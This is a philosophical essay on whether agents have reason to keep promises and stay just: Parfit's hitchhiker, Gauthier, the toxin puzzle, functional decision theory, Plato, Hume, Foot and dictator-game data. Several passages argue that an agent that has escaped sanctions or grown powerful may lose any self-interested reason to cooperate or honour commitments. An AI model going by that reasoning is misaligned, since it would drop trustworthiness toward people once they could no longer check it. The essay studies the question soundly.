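Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, assign numbers to the case. Their traveller will die if the driver leaves him, which he counts as a loss of $1,000,000. She wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, and she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. If this means that she judges both honest and dishonest travellers correctly 99% of the time, a traveller who would pay has an expected gain of 0.99 × $999,000, or about $989,000. One who would not pay gets a ride only when she misjudges him, so his expected gain is $10,000.

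The driver does not have to be nearly so good a judge. Let a be the chance that she judges a traveller correctly, V the value of the ride to him, and c the cost of paying her. Being someone who pays is better for him if a(V − c) is greater than (1 − a)V, which means that

a > V/(2V − c).

If V is $1,000,000 and c is $1,000, a only has to be just over 50%, so a driver who is fairly good at reading faces may be accurate enough. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an online article about the case, the driver asks the traveller whether he has really thought through what he will do in the city, and watches his face as he answers. She has to be a better judge when less is at stake. If the ride only saves the traveller from a cold night, which he would pay $1,500 to avoid, and she charges $1,000, she has to be right more than 75% of the time.

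### Constrained maximization

Gauthier makes a more general argument of this kind in *Morals by Agreement*. He compares two sorts of people who face one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. A straightforward maximizer does whatever serves his interests best on each occasion. A constrained maximizer is disposed to cooperate with people she expects to cooperate, even where she would gain more by cheating them, but not with people she takes to be straightforward maximizers. She also insists on terms that are nearly fair. Otherwise, people could exploit her by offering terms that left her only slightly better off. For example, a driver who knew that the traveller would accept any such terms could demand his house in return for the rescue.

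Straightforward maximizers would do better than constrained maximizers if people could not tell the two apart, because they could cheat unsuspecting constrained maximizers. If everyone could tell them apart with certainty, constrained maximizers would do better, because nobody would make agreements with straightforward maximizers. Gauthier thinks real people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions with less than certainty but better than by guesswork. Esmaeili (2021) sets out Gauthier's calculation for this case in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*.

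Let the payoffs be 1 for exploiting the other side, u₂ when both sides cooperate, u₁ when neither does, and 0 for being exploited. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximizers in the population. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer, the straightforward one exploits the constrained one with probability q.

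A constrained maximizer gets u₁ unless one of two things happens. With probability rp she meets someone of her own sort and they cooperate, which raises her payoff by u₂ − u₁. With probability (1 − r)q she meets a straightforward maximizer who exploits her, and she loses u₁. Her expected payoff is therefore

u₁ + rp(u₂ − u₁) − (1 − r)qu₁.

A straightforward maximizer gets u₁ unless he exploits someone, which happens with probability rq and raises his payoff by 1 − u₁. He can expect

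u₁ + rq(1 − u₁).

Her expected payoff is greater than his if rp(u₂ − u₁) is greater than rq(1 − u₁) + (1 − r)qu₁. Dividing both sides by rq(u₂ − u₁) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u₁)/(u₂ − u₁) + (1 − r)u₁/(r(u₂ − u₁)).

The first fraction on the right compares what people gain by exploiting others with what they gain by cooperating. The second reflects the danger of meeting straightforward maximizers, which grows as they become more common. If u₂ is 2/3, u₁ is 1/3 and r is 1/2, the first fraction is 2 and the second is 1, so p has to be more than three times q. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, a constrained maximizer can expect about 0.42 and a straightforward one about 0.37. If q rises to 0.3, the constrained maximizer can expect about 0.38 and the straightforward one about 0.43.

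The same payoffs give the following thresholds for other populations.

| Proportion of constrained maximizers | p/q has to exceed | If p is 0.6, q has to be below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 5 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.28 |

An honest person among cheats therefore has to be a very good judge of character. Gauthier thinks people who neglect this skill should blame the neglect, not their honesty, when honesty doesn't benefit them. But skill can't help if others are impossible to read. If constrained maximizers had to trust everyone, p and q would both be 1. Their ratio would then be 1, which is never enough, because an agent always gains more by exploiting someone than by cooperating.

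The condition is also harder to meet for agents that can do well alone. If u₁ rises from 1/3 to 0.6 while u₂ and r stay the same, the threshold rises from 3 to 15. When u₁ equals u₂, cooperation brings no gain, and no ratio is high enough to meet the condition. A disposition that benefited an agent while it was weak may therefore stop benefiting it as it grows stronger.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument arguably works only for a single actor entering a population of people who simply follow rules. Such a newcomer can treat r as fixed. If everyone chooses a disposition at the same time, r depends on all their choices, and each person would have to work out the others' choices first. The objection is weaker in the desert case, where the traveller has to convince only one driver.

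### Rational irrationality

Suppose it was in the traveller's interest to become trustworthy, and he did so before he left home. He is now back, and the driver is waiting for her money. Since it was rational for him to acquire the disposition, is it also rational to act on it?

Parfit thinks it may not be. He considers the self-interest theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. On this theory, the traveller had most reason to make himself trustworthy, since that would get him home, but he now has most reason not to pay. If he pays, he acts irrationally because of a disposition it was rational for him to acquire. Parfit calls this rational irrationality. He compares the traveller to Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works until she collapses. She believes happiness is all that matters to her interests, so she thinks it irrational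 to work so hard. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her, and she would be even less happy.

Parfit also tells a story, based on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, in which an armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man will probably lose his family either way, so he takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. He begs the robber to kill the children. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only leave. It was rational to take the drug, but what the man does under its influence is crazy. Parfit concludes that it can be irrational to act on a motive even when it was rational to acquire it and would be irrational to lose it.

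Gauthier replied that the man's crazy behaviour was rational because it convinced the robber. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, therefore changes the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. Nothing the man does afterwards helps to convince him. The man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Being insane is still good for him, but it is very hard to believe that burning them is rational. This seems to refute the general principle that acts are rational whenever they come from a useful disposition. But the case doesn't show that keeping a promise is like burning manuscripts, because the traveller stays sane and paying is what the driver trusted him to do.

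Perhaps the traveller could become trustworthy only by coming to believe that it is rational to keep promises at a loss. On the self-interest theory, it might then be rational for him to have a hypnotist give him this belief. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit denies that this would support the belief. The belief contradicts the self-interest theory, so it is false if the theory is true. If the theory is false, its implications about what people should believe don't matter. In the later essay, he adds that a useful belief need not be true. For example, a demon might reward people for believing that only men called Bertie who wear pink bow ties can act rationally.

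### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, raises the same question without a promise. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire is very good at telling what people intend. If you have the intention at midnight, you will receive the money before it is time to drink, and you may then change your mind and keep the money.

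You clearly have reason to form the intention to drink. But tomorrow you will have the money whether or not you drink, and drinking will only make you ill. Kavka thinks it could not be rational to drink. If you know this and expect to be rational tomorrow, you apparently cannot intend tonight to drink, even though you would gladly put up with a day's illness for a million dollars.

The billionaire is like the driver in that both reward an intention they can detect but cannot enforce. But not drinking the toxin cheats nobody. People who think that the traveller should pay and that the millionaire should pour the toxin away probably believe that the driver has a claim on the traveller. They do not seem to believe that an advantageous intention is enough by itself to give the traveller a reason to act on it.

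### Gauthier's test for keeping an assurance

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, thinks you should drink. He develops his argument from Hume's two farmers. The farmer with the early crop is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, doesn't care about his neighbour, and is a poor liar. The neighbour will help him only if she believes he will help her afterwards, so he does best to give her a sincere assurance. But he cannot sincerely assure her that he will do something if he believes he will have sufficient reason not to. If his reasons depend only on what would be best for him at the time of acting, he cannot give the assurance and has to harvest alone.

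Gauthier concludes that such a farmer has misunderstood his reasons. The farmer wants his life to go as well as possible, and this way of deliberating makes it go worse. Gauthier proposes judging ways of deliberating by all their effects, including the actions they make possible. A farmer who gives weight to his past assurances can get help that one who ignores them cannot. His way of deliberating is therefore rational, and so are the actions it leads to, even when they are not the best for him at the time.

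An objector might say, much as Parfit does, that the farmer should make himself irrational and enjoy the benefits. Gauthier admits that this position is consistent, but he sees no reason to accept an account on which rational deliberation defeats the agent's own aim if another account is available. He also rejects a comparison with belief. A false belief can be useful because the standard of truth doesn't depend on usefulness. Gauthier denies that particular actions have a similar standard of their own. He thinks an action is rational only because of its connection with a good way of deliberating.

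This does not commit him to the view that every assurance should be kept. On his test, it is rational to keep an assurance if you expect that keeping it will leave you better off than if you had given none. If you offer $100 for something worth that much to you, and then discover that the seller would have taken $50, you should still pay, because you are better off than if you had made no offer. But if you promise to meet someone whatever happens, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview, you may break the promise if little depends on the meeting. The traveller easily passes the test, because paying leaves him $1,000 poorer but without the assurance he would have died. If he learns on the way home that a free bus was due ten minutes later, he no longer has this reason to pay.

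You should also drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Gauthier points out that you would accept much worse to get the money. If the billionaire required it, you might spend the night tied to a couch with a tube in your mouth, waiting for a timer to release the toxin. Deciding to drink is surely a less unpleasant way to get the same million. Kavka could agree that it would be less unpleasant, and still say that you cannot decide to do something you will have no reason to do.

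The test can block worthwhile exchanges when assurances involve risk. In one of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help will be worth 8 to a farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, while working alone is worth 5. The exchange is worth 6.4 to him on average, so he should want it. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word will leave him worse off than if he had never given it, so by the test he need not keep it. He can therefore promise only to help if his luck is good. The exchange is worth 10 to his neighbour if he keeps his word and nothing if he doesn't, while working alone is worth 9 to her. His conditional promise is worth only 8 to her on average, so she refuses. Gauthier tries to avoid such results by assessing whole policies instead of single assurances. Keeping an unlucky assurance may then be rational if it belongs to a policy that benefits the agent overall.

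### Why the reason may lapse on arrival

In *Bombs and Coconuts*, Parfit replies to slightly earlier versions of Gauthier's view. He imagines two people on a desert island who cannot deceive each other. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb unless the other becomes his slave. The other protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore all threats, which usually makes threatening him pointless. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore this threat and die. He later held that people should act on a disposition only if they still have reason to believe that acquiring it made their lives go better.

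Parfit then supposes that the disposition saved the man's life some time ago, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition made his life go better, so on the revised view he should still refuse to hand over the coconut, even though he would be free within the hour if he did. The test in *Assure and Threaten* seems to give the same result if it applies to his resolution to ignore threats, because he would have died earlier without that resolution.

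Promises can lead to similar trouble. Suppose the traveller has a rare medicine at home and promised it to the driver, but falls ill on the way and will die without it. If he had promised nothing, he would have died in the desert, so keeping his word leaves him no worse off than if he had never given it. Gauthier allows that people may reasonably change their minds when circumstances differ greatly from what they expected, which would presumably excuse the traveller. But the more such excuses he has, the less the driver can rely on him.

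Parfit thinks that Gauthier could avoid disasters of this kind by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while it is in your interests to have it. But then the traveller has no reason to pay. Parfit argues that Gauthier shows at most that being trustworthy is good for people while they are negotiating. This may be enough to give them a reason to keep one agreement if they are negotiating another at the time. The traveller is not negotiating anything, so it would be best for him to stop being trustworthy, in Parfit's words, "just long enough to break our promise". An agent that has escaped for good and will never again need anyone's trust might do best to lose the disposition permanently.

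The disagreement depends on how the payment is related to the ride. Gauthier treats them as parts of a single course of action, and he is right that the traveller could not sincerely promise to pay while planning to cheat. But when the traveller gets home, he is no longer choosing a whole course of action. Parfit says that the disposition to pay was necessary for the benefit, and that paying is only an unwelcome side effect. Gauthier's argument also relies on the fact that the traveller, in the desert, had to believe he would have sufficient reason to pay, but it does not follow that he has one. Parfit seems to be right on this point, unless it can be shown that the ride and the payment cannot be separated.

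### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) offers a different defence, based on plans instead of dispositions. What McClennen calls a sophisticated chooser adopts only plans that he expects to want to carry out at each later stage. In the desert, he would realise that he was not going to pay the driver after the ride. He might offer his watch as security, but if he had nothing to offer he would stay where he was. A resolute chooser adopts the plan of riding home and paying, and then carries it out because he adopted it for good reasons, even though he would now do better by abandoning it.

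McClennen defends resolute choice on practical grounds, because resolute people can carry out profitable plans that sophisticated people have to give up, and can do so without spending resources to bind themselves in advance. On the same grounds, the traveller can tell himself once he is home that paying the $1,000 does not sacrifice his present interests to those of an earlier self, since even after paying he is better off now than he would be as a sophisticated chooser still in the desert.

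But the traveller at home already has the ride and can keep the $1,000 as well, so he is not choosing between these two positions. He will be moved by his plan only if he thinks that having adopted it for good reasons still counts in favour of carrying it out. Many people think this, and someone who reconsidered every plan whenever it became inconvenient would finish very little. That gives him a general reason not to keep reopening plans, but the reason is weaker for a single payment that he can easily see is no longer worth it to him.

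### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the traveller cannot get the ride without paying for it. They contrast their view with two standard theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, and evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. Neither recommends paying once the traveller has reached the city, because paying cannot cause a ride that has already happened, and learning that he was $1,000 poorer would only be bad news. The superrational argument for sparing weak civilizations does not give him a reason to pay either, at least in its evidential form, because he already knows what the driver did.

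In functional decision theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed procedure that turns beliefs and aims into actions. It chooses the output that would have the best results, taking into account everywhere that the procedure or an accurate model of it affects what happens. The driver has such a model in her head, so her prediction and the traveller's decision are related in the same way as the answers of Oesterheld's two calculators. The traveller therefore pays, because she very probably rescues someone who would pay and very probably leaves someone who wouldn't to die.

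On this theory, the traveller has this kind of reason to pay only if the driver's judgment depends on how he makes decisions. A mere correlation between her judgment and his behaviour is not enough. Suppose she picks up anyone with a local accent because she has noticed that local people keep their promises 99% of the time. Her judgment is as accurate as before, but a local man would get his ride whether or not he was going to pay in the city, so he has no reason of this kind to pay.

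Yudkowsky and Soares compare the desert case with a puzzle about two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other only if she predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. You see that both are full. Most people think you should take both, although many of them also think the traveller should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares say the two problems have the same structure, and that intuitions which differ so much between them deserve little trust. They suggest that people may be influenced because the traveller would be betraying someone who saved his life. This influence may be a bias, but as with the toxin, the betrayal may be the actual reason he should pay.

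Their main argument for leaving the $1,000 is that agents who do so end up richer. Almost everyone who would take both boxes finds one of them empty, and "Parfit's desert is stacked high with the corpses of such agents." They add that anyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed functional decision theory, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children. Parfit could share that pleasure, since he agrees that being disposed to pay can be good for people. He denies only that this makes paying rational.

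Defenders of causal decision theory have a similar reply. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the predictor expected. James Joyce argued in 1999 that such a predictor rewards irrationality, and that rational people are not at fault if they do badly as a result. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards people for what she expects them to do, not for how they decide, and that anyone can get the million by predictably leaving the $1,000. They also object that, by causal decision theory's own standard, people should stop using it before they meet such a predictor. Joyce and Simon Burgess accept this, and think it can be rational to bind yourself in advance to an act but irrational to perform it if you are still free not to.

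The theory also has a technical problem. If the traveller's procedure leads him to pay, he can consider not paying only by imagining that the same procedure gives a different output for the same input, which is like imagining that 6,288 and 1,048 do not add up to 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They expect a solution, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions.

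It is also unclear how closely a real driver resembles a second calculator. She watches for a blush, which may show only that the traveller is nervous. If she is wrong once in a hundred times, some people who will not pay still reach the city, and her predictions about them do not match their decisions. The bomb on the island shows how harmful such a mismatch could be. Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents who follow their theory resist extortion. Such an agent might refuse all threats because others usually foresee the refusal and make none. If someone then threatened it by mistake, the agent would apparently still have to refuse, even knowing that this would kill it.

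### Partners who cannot tell and agents who never had to ask

All these defences assume that the traveller's future conduct affected the driver's decision. As Parfit pointed out, a traveller who can lie well does better by only seeming trustworthy. Gauthier accepts this limit in *Assure and Threaten*, where he considers only people who can expect more from sincerity than from deception. A traveller who lied his way into the car has no sincere assurance to keep. Functional decision theory also gives him no reason to pay if he knows that the driver would have believed him whatever he meant to do.

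Even a sincere promise may not give an agent reason to pay for a benefit he has already received. Suppose an honest traveller meets a trusting old man who gives a ride to anyone who promises to pay. Under Gauthier's test, the traveller must consider how he would have fared without committing himself. An insincere promise is not a commitment, and it would have got him the same ride for nothing, so the test seems to release him from paying. The test also gives him no reason to pay if the old man would have driven him home out of kindness. These results are hard to accept, because trusting and generous people seem to deserve their money at least as much as suspicious ones.

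An agent that has always been powerful is more like the driver than the traveller. It never needed a ride, so it made no promise to get where it is and has no assurance to honour or plan to complete. If it passes someone stranded in the desert, none of these arguments gives it a reason to stop, except perhaps the one from functional decision theory, and that one applies only if others who could help or harm the agent were predicting what it would do.

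The baron's position depends on how he came to power. Suppose he was once a fugitive, and the people of one village hid him after he promised to leave them their fields if he ever ruled the valley. He now rules it, and there is silver under the fields. If the villagers could tell that he meant his promise, and would otherwise have handed him over, Gauthier would say that he has reason to keep it, since his life was worth more to him than the silver. But the villagers had only seen him when he was weak. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares predicting how someone will decide to judging him by his reputation, and a good reputation earned while others can punish him shows only how he behaves under that threat. The villagers would have learned more from seeing him return a purse that nobody knew he had found.

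Even if they judged him well, his reason to cooperate extends only to them and to what he promised. The next village never hid him and he promised it nothing, but it is just as much in his power and may also have silver under its fields.

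## Whether staying just is good for the agent

The baron has made no promise to the next village, but he might still have a reason to spare it if robbing it would be bad for him even without an enemy to make him suffer for it. Plato and Hume thought injustice was bad for people in this way, as did Foot in her early work.

### Plato on the disordered soul

According to the Greek writers, everyone wants *eudaimonia*, which Anderson translates as "prospering" and explains as a life that anyone should be thrilled to live. He contrasts Friends of Justice, who thought a just life was more profitable, with Moral Cynics, who recommended selective and calculated injustice. Plato wants to refute even the most successful Cynic. Glaucon makes this as hard as possible by comparing an unjust man who has a perfect reputation with a just man whom everyone believes to be wicked and who dies under torture.

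In the fourth book of the *Republic*, Socrates answers with a theory of the soul. A thirsty man sometimes refuses to drink because he thinks it would be bad for him. The same thing cannot both want and refuse a drink at the same time and in the same respect, so something in him other than thirst must be holding him back. Socrates calls this part reason and distinguishes it from the appetites. He adds a third part, spirit, the source of anger and shame. His example is Leontius, who wanted to stare at some corpses, fought the desire, gave in and cursed his eyes.

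In a just soul, reason decides what is good for the whole person, spirit supports its decisions, and the appetites obey. Injustice is a civil war among these three parts. Socrates compares justice to health. Nobody thinks life is worth living with a ruined body, however much food, drink and power they have, so it can hardly be worth living with a ruined soul.

If this is right, concealment does not help the wrongdoer. In the ninth book Socrates claims that a man who gets away with injustice is worse off than one who is caught, because the beast in him keeps growing when punishment would have tamed it. To show that power does not help either, he asks us to imagine a god moving a rich man, with his family and fifty slaves, from the city to a wilderness where no free man could help him. The man would be terrified of his slaves and would begin to flatter them, which is how a tyrant lives all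 the time.

The slave-owner's terror is an ordinary fear of sanctions, and it would not trouble a tyrant whose subjects could not hurt him. But Socrates also says that tyrants never have a true friend, since they are always somebody's master or slave. Nobody can get friendship by force, so an agent that wants it has not entirely escaped the circumstances of justice. However, it could make friends by treating a few companions fairly, and still treat everyone else brutally.

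### The orderly thief

David Sachs objected in 1963 that Socrates changes the subject. Glaucon asked about justice in the ordinary sense, which rules out theft, fraud and broken promises, but Socrates defends the value of a well-ordered soul. To connect the two, he has to show that people with well-ordered souls treat others justly and that people who treat others justly have well-ordered souls. He says little to support either claim. He asks whether a man with such a soul would embezzle a deposit of gold, rob temples or betray his friends, and Glaucon agrees without argument that he would not. But a bookkeeper who plans a theft for ten years, lives frugally and never loses her temper seems to control her appetites better than most honest people do.

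Plato describes someone rather like her in the eighth book. His money-loving man is thrifty, hard-working and respectable, but he holds down his worse desires out of fear for his property. Plato says we can see what he is really like when he becomes the guardian of orphans and can cheat them without risk. On this view, his self-control is only one set of desires suppressing another. That may be true of many careful thieves, but it does not seem true of a woman who steals calmly to pay for her son's education and wants nothing that conflicts with that aim.

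Plato also thinks that reason loves truth and goodness as well as calculating. He holds that a strong desire for one thing weakens the others, as water diverted into one channel leaves less for the rest. A person who loves learning therefore cares little for the things people usually steal. Such a philosopher would stay just even with the ring of Gyges, although one who needed gold to finish his research might still be tempted. But this argument does not show that anything is wrong with a soul ruled by reason that only calculates.

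Plato's comparison between souls and cities makes the objection stronger. In the first book, Socrates points out that even robbers in a band must be just to one another to get anything done. The armed settlers have this kind of justice among themselves while they drive the islanders off their farms. If a group can be at peace internally and still plunder its neighbours, Plato needs a further argument to show that a person whose soul is at peace cannot also wrong others.

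### Hume on integrity

Hume looks for the harm of injustice in how people feel about their own conduct. In the *Enquiry*, he explains that our wish for a good name gives us a habit of seeing ourselves as others would, and that in time we come to want our own approval as well. A person with this habit cannot enjoy a secret theft as the sensible knave expects to, because he still sees what he has done and wants to approve of himself.

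Hume's answer to the knave appeals to peace of mind and the danger of giving in to one temptation too many. It also appeals to honest people's aversion to treachery, which no profit outweighs. Honest people also value their sense of integrity and being able to look back on their conduct with satisfaction, which Hume thinks happiness requires. Even a knave who is never caught has given up the enjoyment of a good character, at least in his own eyes, for trinkets. Hume compares what money buys with conversation, study, health and the beauties of nature, which cost almost nothing.

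The danger of yielding to one temptation too many depends on detection, so it does not apply to an agent that has really escaped. The comparison with trinkets fails when the gain is important, as when a man steals medicine for his daughter. The remaining reasons, aversion to injustice and peace of mind, apply only to a person who already dislikes injustice. Hume admits that a man whose heart does not rebel at the thought of villainy has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and that we can expect him to behave accordingly.

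Even for people who would feel remorse, peace of mind cannot be the whole reason to stay just. Suppose that robbing the village would gain the baron 5 units of well-being, and that remorse would then take away 8. He does better to spare the village. But if a drug would prevent the remorse and take away only 1 unit, he does better still to take the drug and rob the village, which leaves him with 4. An honest man would refuse the drug. He cannot be refusing in order to avoid remorse, since the drug would prevent it too. He refuses because he cares about the villagers or about being honest, and that is also why he would feel remorse.

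*Why Be Moral?* (Himmelmann and Louden 2015) collects several recent discussions of this problem. In it, Dieter Birnbacher argues that all such answers are circular, because a moral reason to be moral assumes what the sceptic doubts, while a non-moral reason will appeal only to someone already convinced that morality is precious. Ivar Russøy Labukt is more hopeful about self-interest. He distinguishes strategic reasons, which come from rewards and sanctions, from psychological reasons, which come from sympathy and conscience. He adds that people gain from attractive projects, and that trying to do what one believes right is one that can give structure to a life. He thinks these reasons together support a commitment to morality at least as extensive as most people actually have. Escaping the circumstances of justice removes only the strategic reasons, but Labukt concedes that his case does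 not apply to all persons and circumstances.

In *Why Should I Be Moral?*, Hooker (1986) accepts that people usually have richer lives if they care about something other than their own good, even if they care so much that they sometimes knowingly do what is worse for them. But he argues that caring about a fairly small number of people is enough. Other moral dispositions, such as an unwillingness to rob or lie, benefit a person only if the prevailing code of his society requires them. A settler who loves his family and deals honestly with other settlers therefore already has most of what Hooker thinks self-interest recommends. The settlers' code does not protect the islanders, so if he refused to take their land on moral grounds, he would give up a farm and gain nothing.

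Hooker also doubts that it is best for anyone to have moral dispositions "so strong that they would always get their way". A person might do better with scruples that prevent petty theft but give way when a fortune is at stake. He would have most of the peace of mind Hume describes and of the knave's profits, provided he could forgive himself for the exceptions.

### Foot on hands and eyes

In "Moral Beliefs" (1958), Foot defends a more practical link between justice and the agent's good. She argues that everyone has reason to avoid injury because people, however different their desires, need their hands and eyes to get almost anything they want. Foot thinks everyone has a similar reason to want courage, temperance and prudence, since anyone may have to face danger or resist a pleasure to get what they want.

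Justice is harder to fit into this pattern, since it often seems to benefit other people to the just person's disadvantage. At this stage Foot believes that if justice were not good for the just man, people who recommended it to him as a virtue would be committing a kind of fraud. She begins her reply by asking how the unjust man is supposed to live. If he openly denies that others have rights, even his allies know that he may turn on them, and he has to watch them as closely as they watch him. If he hides his attitude, he can never relax in anyone's company. Foot thinks this vigilance would be an enormous burden.

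She also objects to weighing just acts one at a time. A man who is ready to be unjust whenever it benefits him does not have the virtue of justice, even in a year when it never does. So she asks whether it is better to be a just person or an unjust one. A just person may some day have to die for being just, and Foot regards this as his misfortune, not as evidence that he was unwise to be just. This part of her argument is open to Parfit's reply to Gauthier, because a character that is good to have can still require acts that are bad for the agent.

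An agent who does not need other people raises a different difficulty, which Foot recognizes. She says that we need justice in dealing with people because they are people. The case would be different, she says, if a man needed others only as he needs household objects, and could manipulate them as easily or beat them into reliable submission like donkeys. Some escaped agents are nearly in that position. The baron with enough overseers can beat his villagers into submission. The wearer of the ring still has to pretend, but pretending is much easier for him because he can take off one face and put on another.

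A self-sufficient agent is even further from needing justice. Hands and eyes are useful for almost any purpose, but only in surroundings where seeing and grasping help. Some fish that live in dark caves have lost their eyes over many generations without harm. If justice is useful in the same way, an agent that has no dealings with others can lose it without harm too. Foot's argument works best for the farmer who has already had help with his harvest, since he will spend the rest of his life among people whose trust he needs, but he is also the agent with the most ordinary reasons to keep his word.

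### Dividing money without sanctions

Hume's answer depends on how people feel, so it matters how common such feelings are. Glaucon claims that anyone with the ring would do wrong. Economists have tested something like this claim with the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum of money with a stranger, who has to accept the decision. Neither learns who the other is.

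*Dictator games* (Engel 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred papers, covering over 600 versions of the experiment. On average, the dictators gave away about 28% of the money. A little over a third of them gave nothing, about one in six divided it equally, and about one in twenty gave everything away. A purely selfish dictator would always keep the whole sum, so most of these people had some other motive.

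That motive may have been a wish to look good to the experimenter, who in most such studies can find out what each dictator did. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, designed a double-blind version in which nobody could find out what any dictator did. In each session, twelve of the fourteen dictators got an envelope containing ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two got envelopes containing only blank slips. The dictators took turns opening their envelopes inside a box at the back of the room. They removed any mix of bills and slips that left ten pieces of paper inside, so every envelope felt the same. A stranger in another room who received only blank slips could not tell whether there had been any money to share.

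Of the 36 dictators who had money to divide, two-thirds left nothing, and 84% left a dollar or less. Two left half, and one left nine dollars. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that generosity in these games comes mainly from expectations about how others will judge or respond, and much less from a private preference for equality. Even so, about a third of the dictators gave something to a stranger who could not thank them.

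The double-blind study gives Glaucon some support, but keeping money that an experimenter has just handed out is not theft. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) let some dictators take money as well. Both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5 that he could share. When dictators could only give, 17 of 24 gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, 16 of 46 gave. When they could take all $5, only 5 of 50 gave, and the median dictator took $4.50.

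Other researchers have since found the same pattern, although its size varies widely. In *Dictator giving and taking*, Drouvelis (2023) repeated the experiment with 165 dictators at the University of Botswana, using the local currency. In *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, Abraham and Krčál (2026) ran a related version with Czech students in which dictators could take up to three-fifths of the other player's money. The table shows the proportion of dictators who gave something.

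| Study | Only giving allowed | Could take a little | Could take most or all |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, United States | 71% | 35% | 10% |
| Drouvelis, Botswana | 92% | 64% | 64% |
| Abraham and Krčál, Czech Republic | 64% | – | 42% |

The Czech difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Abraham and Krčál also report that Cappelen and colleagues found a fall from 74% to 34% in 2013. Engel's analysis found no significant effect of allowing dictators to take, but Zhang and Ortmann (2013) redid it in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* and traced this result to how he had coded the studies. In their version, the option to take clearly reduces giving. In Botswana, however, the most common choice was to give away half of the extra money, even when dictators could have taken everything the other player had.

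The result most relevant to Glaucon comes from the last group in List's experiment. These players first spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity, and the experimenter told them they had earned their money. The dictators could then take up to $5 that a stranger had worked for. Only 13 of 47 took anything, 31 neither took nor gave, and 3 gave. Earning the money nearly eliminated generosity, but it also made most dictators leave the other player's pay alone. Respect for other people's property is closer to justice than generosity is, and it was much more robust in this experiment.

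### Motives and reasons

These experiments count against Glaucon's claim that everyone would do wrong, since many people passed up an easy gain, but they are a weak test of what people would do with the ring. A student who leaves five dollars alone may only have scruples of the kind Hooker describes, which give way when more is at stake, such as a kingdom. List's procedures also resembled those of an earlier experiment in which, according to Hoffman and colleagues, the experimenter knew what each person had done, so his dictators may have behaved better than they would have inside the cardboard box.

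The students had also grown up among people who could punish them, and they went back to those people an hour later. Glaucon could say that they were following a habit that sanctions had taught them. Their restraint would still be real, since a habit may long outlast its cause. But this explanation leaves open whether a baron would still have the habit after thirty years without an equal, or whether Hobbes's irresistible man would ever have acquired it.

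Better experiments would still not show what reasons an agent has. Plato thought most people are mistaken about their own good, so he would not have been surprised if all 36 of the double-blind dictators had kept everything. Many doctors smoked in the 1950s even though they had strong reasons to stop. A gift also does not show that the giver had good reason to make it, since he may have misunderstood the instructions or felt a pressure he would have rejected on reflection.

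List's results matter if an agent's reasons depend partly on what it cares about. The dictators who left a stranger's wages alone probably cared about something that taking the money would have violated. If so, Hume's answer applies to them, and they may have had a prudential reason to leave the money. It may not apply to the 13 who took some of it, unless they felt bad afterwards.

### Agents whose hearts do not rebel

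Suppose that two barons are equally strong and safe, but only the first would lie awake for years if he drove the villagers out to reach the silver under their fields. Hume can tell the first baron that the silver is not worth it. He can tell the second only that he is missing a kind of happiness that other people enjoy, and the second baron may reply that he has never wanted it and would have to give up the silver to get it. It might still have been good for him to grow up with a different character, but that gives him no reason to act now as if he had one.

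Plato would deny that the second baron is doing well, however soundly he sleeps, just as a doctor may tell a cheerful patient that he is seriously ill. This avoids Hume's difficulty, because the harm does not have to be felt. But Plato must then say what the harm is. If it is conflict between parts of the soul, the baron may have none. A ruling council or a trading company may be even less prone to such conflict, since it can pursue one aim for generations without anything resembling Leontius's shame.

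In Himmelmann and Louden's collection, Iddo Landau describes another kind of unfelt harm. He argues that a meaningful life must have enough real worth, and that very immoral conduct takes this worth away, whatever the person finds meaningful. The second baron's life would then be worse for what he did to the villagers, even if he never regretted it. But on this account, his life is worse because driving them out was wrong. If that wrong is serious enough to spoil his life, it is hard to see why it should not count directly as a reason to leave them alone.

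## Whether other people's claims give reasons regardless of power

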